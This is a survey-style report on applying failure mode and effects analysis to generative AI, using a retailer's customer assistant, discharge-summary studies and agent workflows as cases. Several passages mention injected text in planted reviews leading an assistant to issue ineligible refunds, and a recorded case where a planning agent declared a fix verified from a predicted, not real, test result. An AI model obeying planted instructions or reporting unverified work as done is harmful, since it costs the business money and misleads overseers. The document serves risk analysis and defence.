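The joint American and German car-industry handbook of 2019 replaces the product with a table that assigns each combination of S, O and D an action priority of High, Medium or Low. If the priority is High, the team must improve the controls or document why the existing ones are adequate. Severity influences the priority most, followed by occurrence and then detection. SAE International added the method to its own standard in 2021.

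Relyence's *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, a software vendor's help page, reproduces the table. It gives High to both the unsupported answer and the harmful advice, and Low to both refund rows. Raising O for the harmful advice from 2 to 4 leaves it at High, so the reversal is gone. (The table assumes the car industry's definitions of the ratings, so using it with radiotherapy ratings is only an approximation.)

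The table can also separate rows that have the same RPN. In their machine-learning example, Mercolli and colleagues asked whether multiplying the three ratings was meaningful. They gave a physician's faulty interpretation of the data a severity of 10. They rated occurrence 6 and detection 2 when the cause was faulty model output, and occurrence 3 and detection 4 when it was human error. Both RPNs are 120, but the action priority is High for the first cause and Low for the second. The row for an unreliable model has the highest RPN in the example, 240, but its action priority is only Medium.

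Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, compared RPN with Action Priority on 10,000 simulated combinations of ratings. An RPN threshold of 100 required action on 5,141 combinations, while 3,199 had a High priority. Acting only on High would therefore save more than a third of the work, but acting on both High and Medium would save none, because together they cover 5,275 combinations. The simulation used each rating equally often, unlike real worksheets.

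A language-model application is likely to have more High rows than the simulation, since any row with O of 8 or more and D of 7 or more is High once severity reaches 4. The table therefore doesn't solve the problem of ratings crowding at the top of the scales. It can also change a row's class abruptly. Harmful advice with an O of 1 is Low whatever its detection rating, so a drop from 10 cases a month to 5 would move it from High to Low.

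The table also favours prevention, because a check has to meet a much stricter standard than a preventive measure to achieve the same change of class. The retailer could bring the unsupported answer down to Medium by improving retrieval until just under 1% of conversations contained a failure, which would leave about 70 wrong answers a month reaching customers. If it relied on better checks instead, they would have to miss no more than 1% of failures, which would leave 15.

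### Severity first

According to Quality Digest (2020), older practice in the car industry required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, regardless of its RPN. Huq and colleagues similarly sort the worksheet a second time by severity. Either rule would bring the harmful advice to the team's attention, whatever its occurrence rating.

A risk matrix goes further and drops the product. Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number* shows one that sorts risks into classes such as "acceptable" and "as low as reasonably possible". The retailer could build a matrix from severity and the number of failures that get past the controls each month:

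| Severity | Fewer than 1 a month | 1 to 50 a month | More than 50 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | Reduce | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| 4–8 | Acceptable | Reduce | Unacceptable |
| 1–3 | Acceptable | Acceptable | Reduce |

The harmful advice (2 a month) and the unsupported answer (210 a month) are unacceptable, and the harmful advice comes first because it is more severe. The injected refund (10 a month) needs reducing, and the wrong amount (about one every four months) is acceptable. The boundaries between these categories are arbitrary, but a manager can read and object to them, which is hard to do with a product of ranks.

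*A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes* (Franceschini and Galetto, 2001) describes a way to rank failures on qualitative scales without converting the ratings to numbers. This suits ordinal scales, but a team that has measured its failure rates would lose information by using it.

### Expected harm from measured rates

PTC's *Criticality Analysis* classes the RPN as a qualitative method and contrasts it with calculations from failure-rate data. For the retailer, such a calculation would be:

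expected harm per month = failures × share that escape the controls × share of those that do damage × average damage

Suppose one in ten customers who receive an unsupported answer acts on it and loses $80 on average. The expected loss is 210 × 0.1 × $80 = $1,680 a month. Injected refunds cost $120 each, or $1,200 a month. Wrong amounts average $30, and an average of 0.25 cases escape detection each month, so the expected loss is $7.50 a month. If one in 100 customers who receive the harmful advice suffers a serious injury, the expected number of injuries is 0.02 a month, or about one every four years.

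| Failure | RPN | Action priority | Matrix | Expected harm per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported policy answer | 288 | High | Unacceptable | $1,680 |
| Harmful advice | 180 | High | Unacceptable | 0.02 serious injuries |
| Injected refund | 80 | Low | Reduce | $1,200 |
| Wrong refund amount | 48 | Low | Acceptable | $7.50 |

The injected refund changes most. It has a low RPN and a Low action priority, but it costs almost as much as the unsupported answer because every case does damage. Its loss is also the least stable figure in the table. An attacker who reused a working text 40 times would raise the month's loss to $6,000, which is a good reason to list injection rows separately.

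To rank the harmful advice against the others, the team has to put a price on an injury. If that price is above $84,000, the harmful advice ranks above the unsupported answer. Bowles also argued, as Shebl and colleagues report, that RPNs generally can't be compared without costs that relate one scale to another, though many people dislike setting a price on injuries.

The dollar figures are less certain than they look. Based on the sample of 400 conversations, the number of unsupported answers could be anywhere from 860 to 2,600, so the $1,680 could be anywhere from about $960 to $2,900 even if the other assumptions are right. The one-in-100 chance of injury is a guess. Rates also depend on how people ask. *Beyond Accuracy* found that risk scores for medical answers rose substantially when the prompt invited advice on managing a condition, and a customer who asks how to mend a boot may similarly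 get more dangerous advice than one who asks whether it can be mended. The team should estimate the harm separately for each kind of question and give a range.

### Can the RPN at least order the discussion?

Defenders of the RPN can accept most of this criticism and reply that the RPN should not be read as a measurement. Huq and colleagues call it a "relative surrogate metric" that directs attention to the failures most in need of control. They expect a team to work down the list until further measures are no longer worthwhile, and note that a measure designed for one step often helps with others lower on the list. At the retailer, the program that checks refund amounts could also check whether the order is eligible, which would stop injected refunds.

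The defence holds up fairly well on the four rows here, because the RPN, the action-priority table and the matrix all pick out the same two failures. A team that discusses both loses little by starting with the wrong one. The defence is much weaker when a team bases a decision on the number alone. With a cut-off of 200, the retailer would act on the unsupported answer and leave the harmful advice alone. Among the American car industry's own manuals, AIAG (2008) suggests not using the RPN as the primary means of assessing risk, and AIAG's *MFMEA-2* (2012), for machinery, advises against thresholds. According to Barsalou, some customers demand thresholds anyway. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* claims that the RPN "enabled objective comparison across risks", which an agenda cannot do.

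A study by Shebl and colleagues also offers some evidence on how well teams choose what to discuss. It compared the worksheets of two English hospital teams, who had analysed the use of two antibiotics, with three years of incident reports. How often the teams expected a failure bore little relation to how often staff reported it, but that comparison covered only 13 incidents, and hospital staff don't report everything. More telling, nine of the 22 relevant incidents were of kinds that neither team had listed, and seven of those nine were omitted doses. Shebl and colleagues still consider FMEA useful for mapping a process but advise hospitals not to set priorities from it alone. The retailer's worksheet has a similar gap. It has no row for leaving out the store-credit rule, so neither the RPN nor any of its substitutes can rank that failure.

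## An FMECA built and tested for generated clinical text

*Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapts FMECA to discharge summaries written by a language model. The next doctor uses a discharge summary to learn what happened during a hospital stay and what care the patient still needs. The group, based in Geneva, asked reviewers to find failures in finished summaries, whereas Shebl and colleagues' hospital teams had to imagine the failures they rated. The group presents its framework as the first of its kind for such summaries.

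The group had already reviewed the research on clinical summarization. Bednarczyk, in *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, concluded that performance assessments were often unreliable and that too few studies looked properly at the effect on patient care.

### From an expert panel to 14 failure modes

A panel of eight experts from several disciplines identified the failure modes through a literature review and brainstorming, and defined five-point scales for severity, occurrence and detection. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, then generated 36 discharge summaries from the real records of four patients at Geneva University Hospitals. Reviewers annotated the summaries independently in two rounds. The final framework groups 14 failure modes into categories.

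The study's abstract doesn't list the 14 modes, identify the most critical ones or give the number of reviewers per summary. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, the protocol for a similar study, has treating physicians sort errors in generated discharge documents into seven categories, including factual errors, omissions, hallucinations, contradictions and linguistic problems such as unsafe oversimplification. These categories overlap. If a document lists a drug the patient never received, one physician could call it an incorrect therapy (a factual error) and another unsupported content (a hallucination).

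Reviewers in Geneva rated the framework's usability at 79.2 out of 100 on an adapted version of the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire. Bednarczyk and colleagues call this good and report that the reviewers were highly confident. The score measures how easy the reviewers found the framework to use, not whether they identified the right failures.

### How far the reviewers agreed

Raw agreement is misleading when failures are rare, as it was for the radiology judge. Cohen's kappa (κ), a common statistic for two reviewers, therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

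κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two of the retailer's staff read the same 100 conversations and mark two kinds of failure (invented figures):

| | Answer too vague to act on | Store-credit rule left out |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark it | 20 | 2 |
| Only the first person marks it | 10 | 3 |
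| Only the second person marks it | 10 | 3 |
| Neither marks it | 60 | 92 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 94% |
| Chance agreement | 58% | 90.5% |
| κ | 0.52 | 0.37 |

Each person marks 30 answers as vague, so chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 58%. The store-credit omission has higher raw agreement but a lower κ, because it is so rare that chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement. The low κ also reflects real disagreement, since both people marked only two of the eight conversations that at least one of them marked.

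The same thing happens with real data. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) reports how often experts agreed on answers to questions about cancer patients' records. Raw agreement was almost identical in two groups of questions, at 75.0% and 74.6%, but κ was 0.34 in the first group and 0.60 in the second. Nearly three-quarters of the answers in the first group were "False", so the experts would often have agreed by chance.

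#### "Moderate to substantial"

Bednarczyk and colleagues describe the agreement as "moderate-to-substantial" for identifying failure modes and "good" for rating severity and detection. Researchers attach different numbers to these words. *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024) uses the customary bands, in which moderate means 0.41 to 0.60 and substantial means 0.61 to 0.80. In *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), moderate means 0.61 to 0.80 and substantial means anything higher. If the Geneva group used the customary bands, its agreement on failure modes was between 0.41 and 0.80.

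Agreement near the bottom of that range can still be enough for an occurrence rating. The retailer's two readers have a κ of 0.52 on vague answers, but each marks 30% of answers as vague, so they would enter the same O. This works as long as neither reader is generally stricter than the other. That level of agreement is too low for one person to clear an individual summary alone, since each reader passed a third of the answers that the other marked as vague.

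The "good" agreement on severity and detection probably covers the easier cases. Two reviewers can compare severity ratings only for failures that both found, which tend to be the obvious ones. Also, statistics for ordered scales often give partial credit for near misses, such as a 3 against a 4, so "good" agreement on the ratings and "substantial" agreement on the failure modes may not be comparable.

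Still, good agreement on ratings is better than many FMEA teams manage at first. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British radiotherapy centre separately rated 34 failure modes on ten-point scales. For 17 of them, the ratings of severity, occurrence or detection varied by more than five points, and the staff had to settle the scores in a meeting. The Geneva reviewers were all looking at the same text and had to guess less. They also used five-point scales, which leave less room to disagree.

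The Geneva reviewers agreed more in the second round than in the first, as reviewers usually do. In *One Prompt To Rule Them All*, three raters scored summaries of product reviews, and their average agreement rose from 0.50 to 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to κ. Their agreement on how specific the summaries were rose from 0.34 to 0.76. Because second-round figures come from people who have practised together, a hospital that adopts the framework should expect agreement closer to the first round's, unless it trains its reviewers too.

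An overall agreement figure can also hide a badly defined failure mode. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) reports κ separately for each failure mode in systems where several models discuss a medical case. Two experts coded 330 cases, with an average κ of 0.76. Agreement was 0.88 on whether a wrong consensus had suppressed a correct minority view, but 0.65 on whether deference to authority had distorted the reasoning. A team could use figures like these to find which rows of its worksheet need clearer wording.

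### Agreement and validity

High agreement means reviewers apply the framework consistently. The framework is valid only if its ratings also correspond to the risk to patients. For example, if a summary leaves out an abnormal kidney result and every reviewer overlooks the omission, they will all agree, wrongly, that nothing is missing.

The Geneva tests covered agreement, usability and content validity, which concerns whether a list of failures is complete and relevant. The evidence on content validity came from structured feedback. People who didn't help write a list may notice more of its problems. Shebl and colleagues showed their two hospital teams' worksheet to outsiders, and one consultant pointed out that it had no failures for checking allergies or recording the patient's weight and age. Only three of the 56 people they contacted sent comments, so even this check was limited.

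A harder test is to compare the ratings with an independent measure of the same thing, and Shebl and colleagues' teams did poorly on it. They mostly rated severity between 5 and 7, with a few 8s, but staff who reported similar incidents had classed every incident as "no harm" or "minor harm". The teams may have been rating the worst outcome they could imagine, while the staff had seen what actually happened. An equivalent test of the Geneva framework would follow what doctors did after reading a faulty summary.

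Detection is probably the least reliable of the three ratings, because reviewers must predict whether someone else would notice a failure. In a preliminary study of 75 clinician reviews, *CARE* (2026) found that clinicians working without help caught 50.4% of the omissions in generated medical summaries. Even a unanimous panel could therefore easily be wrong to expect doctors to notice missing information.

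#### Thirty-six summaries from four patients

Occurrence scores have better support, because reviewers can count how many summaries contain a failure. But 36 summaries are too few to measure the low failure rates that matter in medicine. A failure found in only one of the 36 has a rate of 2.8%, which scores a 9 on the radiotherapy scale. A failure that never appeared could still affect up to 8% of summaries (at 95% confidence, assuming the 36 were independent).

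The summaries weren't independent, either. Each of the four patients had nine on average, which helps to show how much the model's output varies for the same record but not how well it summarizes different patients' records. If none of the four patients took a blood thinner, no summary could have left one out. For a failure that depends entirely on the patient's record, the sample size is effectively four, and finding no failures would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%.

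A larger sample is feasible. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared model and physician summaries for 100 randomly selected hospital stays in San Francisco. A comparison with physicians would also help a hospital interpret the Geneva ratings, because a model's omission of a follow-up appointment is a weaker objection to using the model if physicians omit it just as often.

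### Why a finished document is easier to rate

Most FMEAs rate steps or components before anything has gone wrong. For example, in *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), an FMEA of checks in proton therapy, experts from several centres scored failure modes within a model of the workflow. The report states that these scores do not directly measure clinical risk. Geneva's reviewers instead had a finished text, produced from a known record for a known kind of reader. They could judge whether the dose was wrong without knowing how the model produced the text.

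This probably explains much of the agreement, although Bednarczyk and colleagues didn't compare their framework with a worksheet of components. The fixed list of 14 modes must also have helped, because reviewers only had to recognise failures rather than think of them.

The disadvantage is that a finished document rarely shows why it is wrong. A missing drug could be absent from the hospital's record, cut off before the text reached the model, or left out by the model, and each would need a different fix. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) records causes separately. The study examined a model that reviewed British patients' medication and found 178 failures in 148 patients. An experienced clinician then classified the likely harm, from none to death, if the model's recommendation were followed without further review. The study wasn't an FMEA,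 but its harm classification would fit the severity column because it leaves out the chance that someone catches the mistake.

Reading the whole document also helps with failures that are more harmful in combination. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) found that most failures were subtle distortions or over-interpretations, while the rare severe cases combined gaps in coverage with factual errors. If a summary omits a patient's blood thinner and wrongly reports her kidney function as normal, a reviewer might rate each failure 3 out of 5 in its own row, but a doctor who relied on both could prescribe something dangerous. Reviewers could also give the whole document its own severity rating, which would be a sensible addition to any framework that scores one failure mode at a time.

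### A policy adviser at Ohio State

*Implementing Generative AI in Radiation Oncology*, a conference poster by Faught, Klages and colleagues, describes an FMEA of a tool much like the retailer's assistant. Medical physicists at Ohio State University were considering a language model that would answer questions about their group's procedures, their department's policies and national guidelines. Six of them separately listed ways it could fail, then independently scored the combined list for occurrence, severity and detection.

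The physicists listed 22 failure modes. Only one was on everyone's list: the model's limited ability to handle updates to policies or procedures, which is also the retailer's problem with last year's returns policy. Half of the 22 appeared on just one list each, so a smaller team would have missed many of them. Geneva's panel may have disagreed just as much while brainstorming, since its agreement figures only describe how reviewers used the finished list.

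Fourteen of the 22 modes had an RPN of at least 125, the level at which Faught and colleagues say the radiotherapy task group suggests more attention. Because nearly two-thirds of the modes meet this threshold, it does little to set priorities. Scores from the two studies also can't be compared, because multiplying three of Geneva's five-point ratings would give at most 125.

The physicists also had a language model, supplied with 32 guidance reports, carry out an FMEA of ten failure modes it had listed itself. Six of the ten matched theirs. For those six, the model's RPNs differed from the physicists' by as much as 144, but both sets put the same modes above the threshold. Faught and colleagues present this as evidence that the tool is useful. But both sets of scores are predictions, and the poster does not report how often the adviser gave a wrong answer. The Geneva study is stronger in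 this respect because its reviewers examined text that a model had written.

### Another model, language or task

The list of failure modes should apply to another model better than the ratings do. In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, a larger model wrote longer notes than an earlier one and made fewer errors. But among the larger model's notes, the longer ones tended to contain more errors of commission, meaning wrong or added content. A hospital that replaced GPT-OSS 120B could keep Geneva's 14 modes but would have to recount how often each one occurs.

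A hospital that gave the same summaries to patients would need new ratings for severity and detection, and perhaps more failure modes for unclear language. A hospital working in another language would need to translate the definitions and should test agreement again with its own reviewers.

German cardiologists have already used a similar severity scale. *AI-Generated Discharge Summaries in Clinical Practice* reports that generated drafts needed an average of 6.1 corrections (range 0 to 30). Clinicians rated the potential harm of leaving the errors uncorrected at 2.16 on average, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (catastrophic). A five-point harm scale therefore seems workable elsewhere, but an average is of little use for an FMEA because it can hide a single error rated 5 among many rated 2, and the team most needs to find that error. Geneva's separate scores for each failure mode avoid this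 problem, as do Allaf and Ozcan's tiers for orthodontic answers.

Moving from summaries to conversations would be a bigger change, because a discharge summary has a clear end and a source record to check it against. The retailer's team could treat each completed conversation as a document and have two people mark it against a fixed list, but those reviewers couldn't check the facts that came from the customer.

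Staff time may limit any of these uses. A reviewer who checks 36 summaries for 14 failure modes makes 504 judgements before rating anything. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* studied six months of ordinary FMEA use in hospital care for children and adolescents. Staff proposed 19 topics and completed eight analyses, and a lack of time prevented seven of the others.

Language models could do some of the reading, though not yet reliably. In *CareTransition-Audit*, Dasula, Desikan and colleagues (2026) had 11 models check 50 discharge summaries against 46 questions. The best model agreed with clinicians' answers at a κ of about 0.5, and all of them had trouble recognising when the documentation was unclear. The models' average completeness scores for the same 50 summaries ranged from 54.9% to 74.2%. A hospital that switched models could therefore record a large rise or fall in completeness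 when its summaries hadn't changed.

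## Published analyses of chatbots, copilots and image generators in industry

One of the fullest published FMEAs of a generative system outside medicine is of a text-to-image model. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, mostly from McGill University and Google, applied FMEA and STPA to the model to see whether the two methods, unmodified, would uncover social and ethical risks.

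In workshops, 15 professional artists from six countries described how they used text-to-image models and what harm they thought these could do. Eight people who had developed, evaluated or managed the release of such models explained their work in interviews. The lead author then carried out the analyses, with comments from three colleagues. Each of the two methods took 10 to 12 hours for each of three stages. The total was 60 to 72 hours, which many product teams could probably spare.

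The artists and developers supplied information but didn't do the rating. In one workshop question, artists were asked to score from 1 to 10 how badly a failure had affected them, but the paper doesn't explain whether or how those answers influenced the severity ratings.

### What FMEA and STPA each listed

The first stage was the preparation of training data, for which the researchers used Google's published description of the data behind its Parti model. Most of the steps are filters that remove sensitive records, non-English text, adult content or captions that don't match their pictures. The second stage was a product that combines a prompt filter, the model and a filter on the finished images. In the third stage, a filmmaker used that product to make a storyboard for a client.

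The FMEA covered whether a function at each step could fail completely, work only partly, go too far or have an unintended result. The STPA began with what people could lose, such as creativity, diversity or reputation. The lead author then mapped who or what controls each part of the system and looked for unsafe control actions, which are instructions or settings that cause problems because they are missing, wrong or badly timed.

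| Stage | Failure modes in the FMEA | Unsafe control actions in the STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22, such as a language filter that removes new English words | 22, such as filtering requirements that reach the product team too late |
| Combining the model with filters | 14, such as a prompt filter that rejects harmless prompts | 16, such as new filters that aren't ready when the product launches |
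| Making a storyboard | 11, such as an artist who can't enter prompts in their own language | 9, such as a filmmaker who gives up after a few disappointing images |

Each method produced 47 entries. Twelve of the 22 failure modes in the training data had clear social or ethical implications. One that both methods found, and that the researchers had not seen widely discussed, concerns the filter for non-English text. If the filter doesn't recognise new English words, or words that only some social groups use, it removes the captions that contain them. The model then has little chance to learn those words, and artists from those groups may not get the pictures they describe.

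The STPA also found problems between teams, such as the late requirements. In the assumed product, it found that the team adjusting the model never saw the results of the filter on finished images. It found these problems partly because the researchers included the teams in its diagram, while the FMEA of the first two stages broke down only filters and models. An FMEA of how the teams agree on requirements could have included a row for late delivery. The same person also carried out both analyses from the same notes, so ideas could have carried over from one to the other, and the study can't establish which method finds more.

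### Ratings for six of the 47 rows

The published tables give ratings for only six of the failure modes, on scales from the car industry:

| Stage | Failure mode | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | No filter removes sensitive data | 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 |
| Training data | The filter removes only some of the sensitive data | 9 | 7 | 5 | 315 |
| Training data | The filter also removes data that isn't sensitive | 8 | 7 | 2 | 112 |
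| Product | The prompt filter is out of date and accepts inappropriate language | 6 | 7 | 7 | 294 |
| Product | The prompt filter misses Arabic written in Latin letters | 6 | 7 | 7 | 294 |
| Product | The prompt filter rejects harmless prompts | 7 | 5 | 7 | 245 |

A filter that only partly works gets almost four times the RPN of a missing filter. This is reasonable because a check before training would reveal that nobody had run the filter, while a filter with the wrong threshold may seem to work until the model reproduces someone's data.

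The severity ratings are harder to follow. Rejecting a harmless prompt gets a 7, but accepting inappropriate language gets a 6. The only effect listed for accepting it is that the model doesn't filter such prompts, which repeats the failure mode. The analysis doesn't say what image results or who sees it, so readers can't judge whether 6 is right.

The storyboard stage has a similar gap. When an artist selects an image that could harm its audience, the effect column lists only dissatisfaction with the images, although the STPA has a hazard for videos that spread false and harmful information. The researchers also point out that selecting such an image isn't always a failure, since some artists mean to provoke.

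The occurrence ratings are also judgements, not based on failure rates. The tables have no column for recommended actions and no second ratings. Rismani and colleagues call the exercise illustrative and warn that other assumptions about the system would lead to a different list of failures.

### The search for a worksheet from a live product

The best precedent for a team starting its own FMEA would be a worksheet that a company used to make decisions about a product with real customers. A demonstration on a prototype or an assumed system, such as the image generator, is weaker evidence because it shows that someone can carry out the method but not that the method made a product safer. Teams can get ideas for rows from the illustrative tables that vendors and consultants publish, but these tables aren't evidence that anyone has used them.

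Published FMEA worksheets from live products appear to be scarce. Twelve searches in October 2026, five of a preprint archive, one of a medical database and six of the general web, found none for a generative product outside medicine. This result is provisional because the searches did not cover news archives and none focused on finance. Microsoft based its taxonomy partly on failures in its own agents but published no ratings. Bednarczyk and colleagues worked from real records, but in a hospital. Rismani and colleagues cite a 2022 hazard analysis of models that write code, which is a related method but not an FMEA.

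Many of the papers found describe using language models to support FMEA, rather than applying FMEA to language models. For example, *Knowledge graph enhanced retrieval-augmented generation for failure mode and effects analysis* (2024) describes a chatbot that answers questions about existing FMEAs. One test question was how many failure effects had a severity above 5. The correct answer was 14, but two versions of the chatbot answered 3 and 1. Retrieval was set to supply three entries in that test, so an analyst conducting an FMEA of the chatbot could have predicted from the retrieval step that it would have trouble counting all 14 effects.

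### Construction, manufacturing and pharmaceuticals

Published work in these industries mostly ranks general risks or proposes controls. In the preprint *An Analytical Framework for Evaluating Generative Intelligence Risks in Sustainable Construction*, Mohamed, Al-Mhdawi and colleagues ranked the risks of using generative AI for risk management on building projects. They compiled 30 risk factors from 55 papers and surveyed 80 construction experts. As in an FMEA, they scored each factor by multiplying its likelihood, impact and detectability. They used fuzzy logic, which converts verbal judgements into numbers and allows a judgement to belong partly to two categories. The most critical factors were human error, unavailable data, insufficient training, data breaches and lack of awareness.

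The survey collected opinions about generative AI in general rather than a particular product, so it couldn't lead a team to correct a document or replace a filter. Some of the factors, such as lack of awareness, are causes of failures rather than failure modes. Multiplying the likelihood and detectability ratings also counts some of the same information twice, because the availability of expertise contributes to both and detectability partly depends on how often the risk occurs.

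*TAI-PRM* (Vyhmeister and Castane, 2024) describes an FMEA-based framework for AI that a European project applied with several manufacturing partners. The framework has 11 families of failure, including failures of transparency, privacy and human agency. Its examples of physical causes include sensors, lenses, robot parts and data cables, so a team working on a chatbot could reuse few of its entries.

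Vyhmeister and Castane also combine the RPNs of a component's failure modes into an overall score that takes account of each mode's share of the failures. If those shares serve as weights, the retailer's invented worksheet scores 282 overall, close to the 288 for unsupported answers alone, because they account for 1,500 of its 1,545 failures a month. Eliminating harmful advice, the only failure that could seriously injure a customer, would raise the overall score to 283 because the remaining rows would get slightly more weight. A manager who tracked only this score would therefore see no benefit from eliminating it.

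In drug manufacturing, Bechmann and Albrechtsen (2026), in *Seven Control Layers for LLMs in GMP Decision-Making*, propose controls for language models that review production records or handle complaints. (GMP stands for good manufacturing practice, the rules that drug makers must follow.) The seven layers are:

1. checks on the input
2. retrieval of relevant documents
3. choice of model
4. further training for the task
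5. checks on the output
6. monitoring in use
7. explanations and records of how the system reached its decision.

This would help a team fill in the controls column of a worksheet, but the article has no list of failure modes, no ratings and no live case. It does suggest requiring that the new system miss no more quality problems than the process it replaces, a useful test that needs no RPN. Bechmann and Albrechtsen also recommend giving a sample of tasks to both the system and a person and recording how often they agree. The company would need some cases with known errors as well, to reveal problems that both miss.

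#### A warning letter about a missing step

The consultancy Exponent (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that had used generative AI to write drug specifications, operating procedures and production records. The company said it had not taken basic precautions or done basic tests because the AI's output had left out a necessary step.

Some of the checks that Bechmann and Albrechtsen propose might not have caught this omission. A program that confirms batch numbers and drug names wouldn't detect a missing step. They also suggest having a second model check whether the output follows an internal procedure or a guideline, but the company had used AI to write its procedures, which could have left out the same step. The check would have needed an independent list of required steps.

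Exponent doesn't mention an FMEA in its account. The company may never have done one, or it may have done one and left out the missing step. The lesson about the method would be different in each case.

### Why companies publish so few worksheets

Confidentiality is the best-supported explanation. *FMEA Builder* (2024), a paper on generating equipment FMEAs, uses a proprietary database of 714 worksheets that its researchers could not share. Those worksheets concern machines, but they show that a company can have hundreds of FMEAs that outsiders never see. Rismani and colleagues note that companies generally treat problems with their internal processes as confidential. They chose their three stages partly because public information was available, and told interviewees not to reveal anything proprietary.

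Liability could also discourage publication. If Air Canada had published a worksheet that ranked false statements about fares as a low priority, Moffatt could have cited it before the tribunal. But hospitals also face confidentiality and liability concerns, and some still publish FMEAs. Their staff often have academic reasons to publish, which a retailer's software team probably lacks.

Another possibility is that few product teams use FMEA. Rismani and colleagues cite studies in which practitioners assessed the social and ethical risks of machine learning irregularly, without a consistent method. They expect safety engineering to require changes in staffing and incentives, as well as support from company leaders. Guidance is easier to find than evidence of use. For example, *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, recommends the method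 for finding ethical problems early in development.

The model developers OpenAI and Anthropic already report risks by publishing measured failure rates in their system cards, and may see little reason to add a worksheet of ratings from 1 to 10. But those rates describe a model under test conditions, so the retailer would still have to work out what a failure does when the model is used with its own documents, refund tool and customers.

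### Did the predicted failures happen?

None of these industrial studies reports comparing an FMEA's predictions for a generative product with later incidents. Rismani and colleagues compared their lists with existing research and media reports, which can show whether a failure is already known. They explain that full validation is difficult because the failures they want to predict haven't happened yet.

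*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) derives failure modes from reports of real incidents. It distinguishes this method from FMEA because the analysis takes place after the failure and because public reports don't allow researchers to examine a system's individual components. Such reports can help a team find failure modes missing from its FMEA table, but they can't confirm an occurrence rating because they don't include the total number of uses.

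Shebl and colleagues tested how well FMEA worksheets predicted failures by comparing them with incident reports, but their study didn't involve AI. Li and colleagues checked their list of agent failures against later papers, but they drew the list from recorded failures, not from an FMEA.

The retailer could run its own test by saving a dated copy of the worksheet before launch and comparing it with incidents over the next six months. Suppose, with invented figures, that 42 of 60 incidents match a row in the worksheet. That is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 80% if the incidents are independent. The team should also count the different kinds of incident, because 40 repetitions of one predicted failure could keep the percentage high even if the worksheet omitted several other kinds.

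Someone who hasn't seen the ratings should do the matching, and a match should require the same function, deviation and condition. Without those criteria, a vague row such as "hallucinates" would match almost any false answer and make the worksheet look better than it was. The list of incidents shouldn't come only from complaints, which miss most failures.

Testing the ranking is harder because a good FMEA leads the team to prevent the failures it predicts. If the team gives injected refunds a high priority and blocks them, the lack of losses could make the high priority look like a mistake. The team should therefore log the failures that its controls stopped as well as those that reached customers. If the refund check blocks 12 attempts to refund ineligible orders after the model has read planted reviews, the prediction was right even though the retailer lost nothing. If the check blocks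 none, the team needs to search the reviews for planted text to tell whether the assistant resisted attacks or nobody tried one.

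## FMEA of agent workflows

In an agent workflow, the model can act on its own false statement before any customer reads it. For example, if it wrongly notes that an order is still within the returns period, it may then pay the refund, email a confirmation and mark the order as returned. The email and the order record both describe the refund accurately, so checking them wouldn't reveal the original mistake.

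*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that divide office work between them, describes a recorded case from a group of coding agents. One agent reported that it still had to install a library before it could run a test, and it included the output it expected. The planning agent mistook this prediction for a real result and declared the software fix verified. The first agent's message was true, so the failure arose in the handoff.

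### Compounding over 20 steps

Suppose a workflow has n steps, each succeeds with probability p, and one error anywhere spoils the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of a correct result is:

pⁿ

If each step of a 20-step workflow independently succeeds 95% of the time, the whole workflow succeeds only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the time. Individual steps and the whole workflow therefore need separate occurrence (O) ratings. To keep the workflow's failure rate below 1%, which rates a 7 on the radiotherapy scale, each step could fail only about 0.05% of the time, which rates a 3.

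Few real workflows follow this formula. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions (all figures invented):

| Assumption | Tasks with a correct result |
|---|---|
| 20 independent steps at 95% | 36% |
| Half the tasks are easy (99% per step) and half are hard (91%) | 48% |
| A check catches 80% of errors, and a retry is as reliable as a first attempt | 79% |
| The same check, but a retry works only half the time | 54% |

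In the second row, average reliability is still 95% per step, but the errors cluster in the hard tasks, so more of the easy tasks have no errors. The check and retry in the third row raise each step's reliability to 98.8%. Much of that gain disappears if the second attempt tends to fail for the same reason as the first, which is likely when the same model works from the same input.

If a check stops the workflow instead of triggering a retry, 36% of tasks finish correctly, 51% stop at their first error and 13% continue because the check misses that error. The last two outcomes need separate rows because a stopped refund is an inconvenience, while a wrong one costs the retailer $120.

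Some actions aren't safe to retry. If the refund tool pays but its confirmation gets lost, a second call pays the customer again. The retailer can prevent this by giving each refund a reference number, so that the payment system rejects the duplicate.

### Stakes, reversibility and reach

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* names three factors that determine how much monitoring an agent needs: the stakes of its actions, whether anyone can undo them, and the agent's affordances, meaning what its design enables it to do. The last column of the table, which relates these factors to FMEA ratings, is not from the paper.

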